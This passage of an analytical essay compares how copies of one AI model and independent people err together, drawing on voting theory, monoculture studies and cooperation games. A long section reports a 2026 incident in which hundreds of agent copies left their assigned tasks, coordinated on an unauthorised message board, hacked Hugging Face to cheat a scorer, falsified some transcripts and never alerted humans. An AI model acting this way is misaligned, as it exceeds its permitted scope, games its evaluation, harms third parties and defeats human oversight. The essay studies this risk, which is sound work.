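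How likely a failure is to spread through a group of redundant parts also depends on its cause. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that failures caused by the environment, such as heat or debris, are two to three times as likely to spread as the average failure. Design errors are 40 to 80 percent more likely to spread than average, and faults internal to a part, such as wear, are about half as likely. For copies of a model, the weights correspond to a shared design, and common inputs correspond to a shared environment. Complete common-cause failures at US plants fell from 5 a year in 1997–2001 to 0.5 a year in 2017–2020, so a high correlation between redundant parts need not be permanent.

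### When the copies vote

A company might protect itself by having several agents check each decision and following the majority. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters are right independently of one another, each with the same probability above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives figures for 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time if they err independently, but only 70 percent of the time, the same as one adviser, if they are copies that always agree.

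Changing the number of votes required doesn't solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* proves that as the correlation approaches 1, every rule of the form "accept if at least *k* of *n* agree" accepts with the same probability as a single agent. This is why the vault table's column for identical copies is 20 percent in every row.

Correlation can be fairly harmless below a certain point, though. A standard way to model dependence between voters is to add an opinion leader whom each voter sometimes follows. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates such models into correlations. Suppose the leader and the voters would each be right 70 percent of the time on their own, and each voter copies the leader's vote a quarter of the time. The correlation between voters is (1/4)², or 1/16. When the leader is wrong, each voter is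 still right with probability 0.75 × 0.7 = 52.5 percent, so the majority of a very large crowd is right.

If the voters copy the leader half the time, the correlation between voters rises to 1/4. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 35 percent of the time, so a large crowd's majority vote is wrong whenever the leader is. The majority's accuracy therefore drops from near certainty to 70 percent. This drop occurs once voters copy the leader more than about 29 percent of the time, because each voter's chance of being right when the leader is wrong then falls below half.

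Agents can also make the same mistake without following anyone. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, which is a common cause of their votes. If that evidence is misleading, it can mislead all of them, however many there are and however independently they think. A forged invoice could likewise mislead different AI models that read it.

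### One trigger for every copy

The calculation for a day without a trigger leaves out the 40 percent of clerks who steal only after one. The chance that all copies of one randomly drawn clerk steal is 20 percent without the trigger. It rises to 60 percent once the trigger reaches every copy, because the clerk drawn may be one who steals only after a trigger.

Suppose each conditional person has a different trigger. One clerk steals when short of rent, another after a quarrel with the manager, and each trigger is present on one day in ten. A randomly hired clerk then steals on a given day with probability 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the company can expect 240 short tills, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the clerks are copies with a single shared trigger, also present on one day in ten, there is a 24 percent chance that they all steal on a given day, so the averages match again.

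The difference grows over time. In a year of 250 working days, the human clerks would practically never reach 500 thefts in a day. For the copies, the chance of at least one day on which everyone steals is 0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9²⁵⁰), or about 60 percent. Even if the trigger were present on only one day in a thousand, the chance would be 29 percent. A rare trigger is therefore less reassuring when a model stays in use for a long time, and someone who wants to cause harm may trigger the thefts deliberately.

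This comparison depends on people having separate triggers. In the original company, one rumour triggers all the conditional clerks. Thefts there would pass 500 whenever the rumour reached everyone, but copies of one clerk would pass that number with a probability of only 60 percent. In practice, people's triggers are not entirely separate. Many of Colzani and colleagues' participants lied after seeing a partner lie.

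Copies can also meet a trigger separately. If the trigger is something a copy might read, and one copy in ten reads it on a given day, a conditional model would leave about 100 tills short that day instead of 1,000, and the company would stay far below the bankruptcy threshold.

### When the average changes too

Thefts from separate tills add up, so copying doesn't change their average. When agents compete for the same things, similarity can also make the average outcome worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. A *monoculture* is when many decisions rest on the same model or on very similar ones. In their model, monoculture can do harm even without a shock that makes all the decisions fail together, which is the usual worry.

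Two firms each want to hire one candidate from the same pool, and each relies on an imperfect ranking of the candidates' true value. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those made by the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

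A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. In the Mallows model, one of two models of ranking error that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

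| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.233, when both could have had 1.241. If the shared ranking wrongly puts a weak candidate near the top, the firm that chooses second has no independent opinion to correct the mistake.

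Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off, provided two conditions hold. The firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with the first firm's ranking when the two are equally accurate. It must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

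The conditions do not always hold. Under another common model of ranking errors, independence gives no advantage. In one example with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. The losses can also be small, about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples and less than 1 percent in the table above.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve by each pursuing its own interest. This holds if no candidate has negative value and, roughly, if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can be biased without limit, the loss can also be unlimited. A factor of two is still a large possible loss, but the result means that monoculture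 among reasonably accurate advisers need not be ruinous.

Training several models instead of copying one may help. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider someone who applies to several banks for a loan. If five banks train their models on independent data and each model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting this applicant, the chance that all five do so is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the banks train on the same data, and it contains nobody like the applicant, all five models may reject them for the same reason. Retraining with different random choices helps only when those choices caused the error, and it can't supply evidence missing from the data.

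### Risk that more agents do not remove

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, applied similar reasoning to financial markets. They split each AI trader's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, and tends to close it. The rest is a response to other things, such as recent trends or the wording of the news. If this second part has variance σ² for each trader and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of its average across *N* traders is

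(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

This is the earlier variance formula divided by *N*². As more traders join, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second, ρσ², stays the same. Ross and colleagues call it a risk floor. If the errors were independent, they would average out in a large market and there would be no floor.

Ross and colleagues estimated the floor by giving seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The variance of a single model's unexplained actions was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of that variance. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, and they conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause. That conclusion seems too strong for an experiment with only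 seven models, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent evidence.

The researchers also simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share grew. Then they gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders.

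Shared behaviour therefore helped or harmed the market depending on whether the shared information was true. The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage came from models following instructions. The experiment does not show how easily false news alone would mislead traders. Ross and colleagues also did not test how the pricing error changes with the number of traders, so the simulations do not directly confirm that a floor on that error persists in a large market.

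Their framework also separates similarity due to belonging to the same family of models from similarity due to shared surroundings. If a market contains *F* equally common families, the part of the floor due to family resemblance falls to 1/*F* of its size, but the part due to shared surroundings stays the same. In the simulated market, much of the part due to shared surroundings was artificial, because all the traders started with the same holdings and so ran out of cash or stock at similar times.

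### Which assumptions matter most

The comparisons give people and copies the same 20 percent chance of exploitation. A developer who trains for honesty might reduce the copies' chance to 2 percent. Copies would then have a 2 percent chance of robbing the vault that one thief can empty, compared with 89 percent for ten people. However, a thousand copies would also have a 2 percent chance of bankrupting the company, while independently hired clerks have practically none. Better training can therefore make copies far safer than people where one thief is enough, but no realistic improvement in training would match the protection that independence gives where harm needs hundreds of thieves.

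That protection depends on the clerks being independent, which they are not if they share a manager, a town and a lunch table. With a correlation of 0.01 between clerks, 500 thefts on a quiet day would still be extremely unlikely. A rumour that reached every clerk would be much more dangerous, because it would raise the expected number of thefts.

Copying can also change the expected damage, even though it leaves the average number of thefts the same. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of thefts, because each theft makes the others harder to absorb. The average of a squared number is the square of its mean plus its variance, which comes to 40,160 for independent people and 200,000 for copies. Copying would then make the expected damage about five times as large. If the first few thefts did most of the damage, copying would reduce the expected damage instead.

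All the figures for identical copies also assume a correlation of 1, which requires that the clerk either always steals or never does, and that all the copies face the same situation. If each copy instead stole independently, with a known chance of one in five, the correlation would fall to 0 and the standard deviation to 13. Finding where real copies fall between these extremes would require measurement.

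## How alike copies of one model behave

The calculations for a thousand identical clerks assume that copies do the same thing in the same situation. Researchers can test this more easily with a model than with a person, because they can put a model in exactly the same situation repeatedly, with no memory of earlier attempts. Few have tested honesty this way. Most of the evidence comes from simple choices and cooperation games, and the largest real case is an attack that hundreds of AI agents carried out together in July 2026.

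### Copies that give the same answer

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models 12 open questions. Each called for any example of something, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In one version of the experiment, any valid answer was acceptable. In a second, participants earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as another participant of the same kind. In a third, they earned it only if their answer differed from the other participant's. Each model answered each question 50 times in each version, starting afresh every time.

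The table shows how often two randomly chosen answers to the same question matched. The figures for copies are averages over the 16 models.

| | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer will do | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

When they had no reason to match, two copies of one model gave the same answer four times as often as two people did. If a question had seven equally popular answers, two respondents would match 14 percent of the time. Even with just two equally popular answers, they would match only 50 percent of the time.

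The last row is more surprising, because choosing at random is an easy way to earn the reward for differing. Two participants who each pick a random letter of the alphabet will match only about 4 percent of the time. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike can settle on the same one. The models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write out a long list and choose from it at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, also helped, but even at extreme settings the copies were worse than people at avoiding each other's answers.

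The models varied widely. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93 percent of the time even when matching lost them the reward, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 did so 11 percent of the time. Naming a colour is also very different from deciding whether to cheat. Still, the results suggest that randomness in how a model generates text makes its copies differ less than one might expect.

### Cooperation among copies

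Cooperation games are closer to honesty, because a player can gain at someone else's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each player earns 7 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing.

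Researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played this game with their neighbours in a network, round after round, but replaced the people with copies of a model. After trying nine models, they chose Meta's Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average level of cooperation was closest to the human one.

One of the networks was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. People cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average and the copies in 29 percent, but people differed from one another much more than the copies did. The standard deviation of cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the copies.

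Some of this variation is luck. If every player had the same 29 percent chance of cooperating in each of 50 rounds, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. So the copies on the grid varied little more than a single player would if it played the game 625 times. Most of the variation among the people must have come from real differences between them.

The other network was irregular, with 604 players who each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The standard deviation for the copies rose to 15 points there, close to the 16 for people. The copies had the same weights as before, but their situations were less alike. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours the same but reshuffled the neighbours every round, the standard deviation fell to 9. This suggests that the copies had differed largely because each had spent the game with its own set of neighbours. Copies of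 one model can therefore behave almost as variously as a group of people if their surroundings differ enough and for long enough.

Copies and people can also have similar average cooperation rates but follow different rules. People's chance of cooperating depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on their own last move. The copies' chance of cooperating often changed more sharply with the number of cooperating neighbours. On the grid, copies that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people.

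Some models hardly respond to a change that matters a lot to people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people who had played a hundred rounds. People cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 percent when partners kept changing. One model, Qwen, cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. The experiment was small, and the "changing" partner was actually a copy of the same model with no memory. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports similar rigidity in six Qwen models of different sizes. Their contributions to a shared pot stayed flat or rose over the rounds, while people's fell.

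Larger and newer models can be very sensitive to the situation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven companies played 38 games. In cooperation games that were announced in advance to last ten rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time in every round up to the ninth. It never cooperated in the tenth round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. People typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time at the end of such games.

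Gemini 3 Pro behaves like a conditional type here, and the last round triggers the same choice in every copy. In that round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time, so its copies split almost evenly. How closely copies match therefore depends on the situation as well as the model. If each copy independently cooperates with the same probability *p*, two copies will match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². In the last round, this is 100 percent for Gemini and 51 percent for Claude.

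### How much one model differs from another

An employer could try to restore some of the variety of a human staff by using several models. Affonso's results suggest this could work, at least for cooperation, since the models' average cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates also allow a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation, which was assumed in the examples with clerks. Affonso gives the rates of 18 of the models, exactly or within a narrow range. Their mean, *m*, is about 42 percent, and their standard deviation is about 22 points. Dividing the variance by *m*(1 − *m*), as in the beta-binomial model, gives a correlation of about 0.2. So if a company picked one of these models at random and ran a thousand copies in separate games, the copies' average cooperation would be about as unpredictable as that of five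 independent agents. This estimate is for cooperation averaged over many situations, and the correlation for cheating could be quite different.

Which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. For example, Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. But the company is not a reliable guide to how its next model will behave. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across generations. An employer who upgraded to a new version could therefore change how every copy behaves at once.

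In other respects, different models are much more alike. Affonso found little variation between them in games that test strategic skill. Ballestero and colleagues found that answers from different models matched 36 percent of the time when neither matching nor differing was rewarded. That is about halfway between the rate for two people and the rate for two copies of one model, so using different models removed only about half of the extra similarity that copies show compared with people.

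Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. In a separate set of 349 models answering harder questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

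Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. In the set of 71 models, shared errors were about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. In the larger set, the company mattered more than accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms use language models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model chosen at random from those available, around 20 percent of applicants got none.

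### Too alike compared with what?

Two models could agree often just because some questions are easy and others are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any claim that models are "too alike" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. They show that a reasonable change in that baseline can make the excess agreement almost disappear.

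Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent of questions. Now suppose each model gets 95 percent right on an easy half of the questions and 45 percent right on a hard half. Each still averages 70 percent, but both are right or both wrong on about 70 percent of questions, even if their results are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones.

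When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in this way, using data that Kim and colleagues had also used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models the excess became slightly negative. But this does not show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard.

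Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a set of very similar prediction programs. The programs seemed almost uncorrelated when they were measured only against one another. The correlation became visible once the researchers added programs of other kinds, for which different cases were difficult. Similarity is therefore hardest to measure when everything in the sample is similar. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

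Their objection matters less for some purposes than for others. A company that wants to know how many tills could come up short on one day needs the total correlation, whatever causes it. If a rumour reaches every shop and leads every clerk to steal, all the tills are short regardless of why the clerks acted alike. But if the company wants to know whether replacing people with copies would make matters worse, it has to compare people and copies in the same situations. Ballestero and colleagues gave people and models the same questions, although their comparison still depends on which people took part. They deliberately recruited from a single country, and a more varied group would probably have agreed even less.

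### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a collection of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

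OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found and used a message board that agents had set up without permission, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it in less than a week. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which began in earnest on 11 July. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

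The share of agents that joined the attack could be very small or very large, depending on which agents one counts. The first row of the table assumes that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | under 4% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

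Most of the agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. They were not trying to steal answers. Agents could have several motives. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

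The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent declined to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human about the activity, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting it was not their task, and others saw no way to report it and did not look for one.

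Agents did respect a few limits. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent accepted the veto. Another agent continued with the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

### What separated the agents that joined

The agents differed most obviously in their tasks. According to ExploitGym's developers, about 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led some of them to the message board, while agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look.

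A second difference was whether an agent found the board, which only 1,200 did. If 20,000 agents received a typical mix of tasks, at least 6,000 had impossible ones, so most of those 6,000 never used the board. Some agents had also stopped running before the attack began, which helps explain why the share that joined is much lower among all 1,200 board users than among the 533.

All of this is consistent with the copies sharing one conditional disposition and acting differently because their situations differed. Nearly all of the agents in the attack had the same weights, and they differed from other agents in what had happened to them, like the rumour reaching some shops and not others. The figure for the 533 suggests that most copies would have joined in similar circumstances, although under 4 percent of agents did join. Taken alone, that low percentage could have been mistaken for a sign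 that the model contained a small dishonest minority.

There is also evidence that copies act alike without following one another. The agent that started the main message board did not know that other agents had set one up about five hours earlier. Two agents each thought of creating personal mailboxes on the board, apparently without having seen the other's. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

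The trigger is less clear. An impossible task may have been enough to make a copy cheat, and the board may only have let it cheat on a larger scale. Or a copy may have been willing to cheat all along but had no need to when its task was solvable, which would make it closer to an exploitative type that had not yet been tempted. The counts fit both explanations. The agents also expected the scorer to read a record of their actions, so they did not think their cheating was untraceable, and the incident is not a large version of the die-roll experiment.

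### Other explanations for the agreement

Imitation could explain much of the near-unanimity. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to get files from Hugging Face, and the share then rose quickly to over 90 percent. The agents could read one another's reports, and a quarter of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour were following an assignment or a division of labour. Their decisions are therefore not hundreds of independent tests of what a copy would do alone.

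An experiment on lying by Colzani and colleagues suggests that people imitate each other too. Human hackers given the same impossible tasks and the same message board might also have joined in large numbers, but there is no such group to compare with. If imitation was the cause, though, most of the copies seem to have shared a readiness to imitate. It makes little difference to an employer whether a thousand clerks steal because each has the same idea or because they follow the first who does.

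Training may have encouraged the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. If so, misplaced obedience explains part of their behavior better than a desire to cheat does. But it would not explain why the agent that started the board was already looking for a way around its task before anyone had sent it a message. Either tendency would be present in every copy because the copies share the same weights, but the two would need different remedies.

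The choice of transcripts matters more. Wijk and colleagues received the transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main board, plus an earlier set that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. They believe these agents were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. But the transcripts cannot show what happened to agents that had impossible tasks but never reached the board, some of which may have given up honestly or cheated alone.

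The 533 agents are an even more select group, because an agent that found the board, disapproved and left within an hour would not be among them. The figure of over 90 percent therefore applies only to agents that had stayed for hours on a board largely devoted to cheating. Some agents counted as joining may have taken part only briefly.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because they were far too long for three people to read in six days. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The agents had also made small, deliberate falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

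This probably affects the account of the agents' motives more than the overall counts. The number of messages comes from a simple search of the board's contents. Sol classified which agents had joined the attack and which had considered alerting a human, so those figures could be wrong. However, an analyst biased in the agents' favour would have had good reason to report refusals and attempts to warn people, and Sol found hardly any.

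Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main set, or about 10 percent, but only about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. If both percentages are accurate, copies of Sol that reached the board were about half as likely to join as copies of the internal model. The difference could be due to rounding or to when the two groups were running, but it is at least a hint that the board affected the two models differently and that the disposition in the weights made a difference.

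### Whether many copies act as one agent

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, objects that many copies of a model need not act as one agent. Copies can share a disposition without sharing a goal. A thousand copies of a thief may all steal, but each may want the money for itself and be willing to steal from the others.

Some of the game results support Barnett. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round, whoever the other player was. Two copies of it would behave almost identically but nearly always defect against each other, leaving both worse off than if they had cooperated. Telling the models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment that they were playing against an identical copy affected their written reasoning, but it also did little to change how often they matched or avoided each other's answers.

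The July incident also offers some support. The agents did not begin as a team and had to invent ways to assign work and veto one another's plans. These methods worked in many cases but sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another reacted furiously when it found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages to prove who had sent them, which a single agent would not need to do.

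But the agents also cooperated far more than their separate tasks required. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several assistants working for one main agent. Instead, the investigators found 1,200 separate agents, hundreds of which had organised themselves into large projects. Cotra notes that they did not free-ride on others' work, as selfish agents might. Some agreed to experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing their tasks, because the results would help the rest.

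Barnett's distinction is sound, but it offers limited reassurance. The danger described by the damage threshold exists even if the copies are separate agents that don't know about each other. A company can go bankrupt because 500 clerks each steal for private reasons. The danger would be smaller if the copies differed in a way that made enough of them refuse or report the others. In July, among all the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused completely and none that told a human.

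The incident was also an easy test of cooperation, because the agents had little to compete over. They were all trying to get past the same scorer, and one agent's success didn't hurt the others' chances. Copies that worked for rival companies might behave more as Barnett expects. Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others, which was the closest they came to a real conflict of interest, but several of those agents already believed they had no chance of passing.

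## What a society gains from a mixture of types, and what copies lose

The optimistic argument about AI assumes that societies cope with the level of dishonesty people show. One reason they cope is that most people around a cheat are not cheating at that moment, and some of them object. In a group of copies of one AI system, there may be none that object. In the transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face, investigators found no agent that alerted a human.

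### How people contain cheats

Suppose two randomly chosen colleagues see each theft from a till, and every clerk who isn't stealing that day reports what they see. On a quiet day, 20 percent of the original thousand clerks steal, so at least one witness reports the thief 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.2²). On a day when the rumour reaches everyone, 60 percent steal and the chance of a report falls to 64 percent. Copies of an honest clerk would never steal, but if the staff were all copies of a clerk who steals every day, nobody would report a theft because every witness would also be stealing.

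Real colleagues may avoid confronting a thief, because it takes effort and makes enemies. Economists use the *public-goods game* to test whether people will accept such burdens. *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (Gächter and Thöni, 2005) reports a version run with students in St. Gallen, in which three players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.6 tokens to every player, including the one who contributed it. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 36 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player keeps everything while the others contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Economists call such a player a *free rider*.

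Students in randomly formed groups contributed 9.5 tokens on average over ten rounds. The average was 16.4 in other random groups, where players could see each member's contribution and pay to punish. Each token they spent took 3 tokens from the target. Players mostly punished free riders, although players in the least cooperative groups sometimes punished cooperators too. Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, suggest that people who cooperate hate being the "sucker", and so may punish free riders even when it costs them.

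Honest people do not do all of this work. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018) classified 628 people by how they cooperate and how they punish. The two usually went together, but a sizable share of free riders punished other free riders, and some people who cooperated did not punish anyone. A further experiment showed that groups cooperate well only if they include people who punish free riding.

Another protection is that large wrongs usually need many people, and some of them may refuse. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union ordered a special-forces unit, the Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused and the coup collapsed (MacAskill and Davidson, *The importance of AI character*, 2026). The plotters needed that particular unit, so the coup could fail without most Soviet soldiers being principled.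 But a mixed army can also help plotters. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening (Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025).

Institutions can also avoid admitting people who cheat, or remove them later. Gächter and Thöni cite a large American steel producer that paid workers by group results and tried to prevent free riding by recruiting "farm boys", whom it expected to share certain values. Dismissal can work even when an employer cannot screen applicants. If the clerks' company catches and dismisses all 200 constant thieves and hires replacements from the same population, about 40 of the new clerks will be thieves. Repeating the process leaves about eight.

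Replacing one copy of a model with another achieves nothing, but a company that switches to a better model gets rid of every thief at once, which no employer of a thousand people could do.

### Cooperation that depends on other people

Free riders do more damage than their own missing contributions, because many people stop contributing when others stop. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this with 44 students in Zurich. The students played in groups of four, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Each student filled in a table with how much they would contribute if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. One student in each group, chosen at random, had to contribute the amount listed in their table, which gave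 everyone a reason to fill it in truthfully.

Half of the students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, or 30 percent, entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

These proportions have held up fairly well. In *Conditional cooperation*, Gächter (2006) reports 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders in a later experiment of the same kind. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. People behave similarly outside the laboratory. Gächter describes a field experiment at the University of Zurich in which students were more likely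 to donate to two student funds after reading that 64 percent of others had donated than after reading that 46 percent had.

A conditional cooperator is a conditional type who responds to other people's conduct. If everyone in a group is a conditional cooperator, the group's behaviour can depend heavily on how it starts. Suppose a *matcher* contributes the average of what the other three group members gave in the previous round. The table shows where the matchers' contributions settle in four groups.

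| Members of the group | Matchers' eventual contribution |
|---|---|
| Three matchers and one free rider who never contributes | 0 |
| Three matchers and one person who always contributes 20 | 20 |
| Two matchers, one free rider and one person who always contributes 20 | 10 |
| Four matchers | The average of what they gave at the start |

Three matchers who start at 20 alongside a free rider drop to 13.3, then 8.9, then 5.9, because one of the three contributions each matcher averages is always zero. In the first three groups, the starting point makes no difference in the long run, because somebody in the group doesn't respond to the others. In a group of four matchers, everyone responds to the others, so they stay at whatever level they all start at, whether that is 20 or 0.

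Most real conditional cooperators don't match others exactly. Only four of the 22 in Zurich did, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the other members of their group. If four people each give 10 percent less than the others' previous average, contributions that start at 20 fall to about 8 by the tenth round. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that stable cooperation was very unlikely without further help, even though conditional cooperators were the most common type.

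A sharper rule makes both extremes stable. Suppose an agent contributes all 20 tokens if it expects the others to average at least 10, and nothing otherwise. If four such agents expect an average of 12, they all contribute everything, and each finds that the others gave more than it expected. If four agents with the same disposition expect an average of 8, they all contribute nothing, and each finds that it was right to be cautious.

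People bring different expectations to a game, so some groups start well and others badly. Copies that read the same instructions are likely to have similar expectations. A thousand separate groups of copies could therefore all cooperate or all fail to, and one sentence in the system prompt might determine which.

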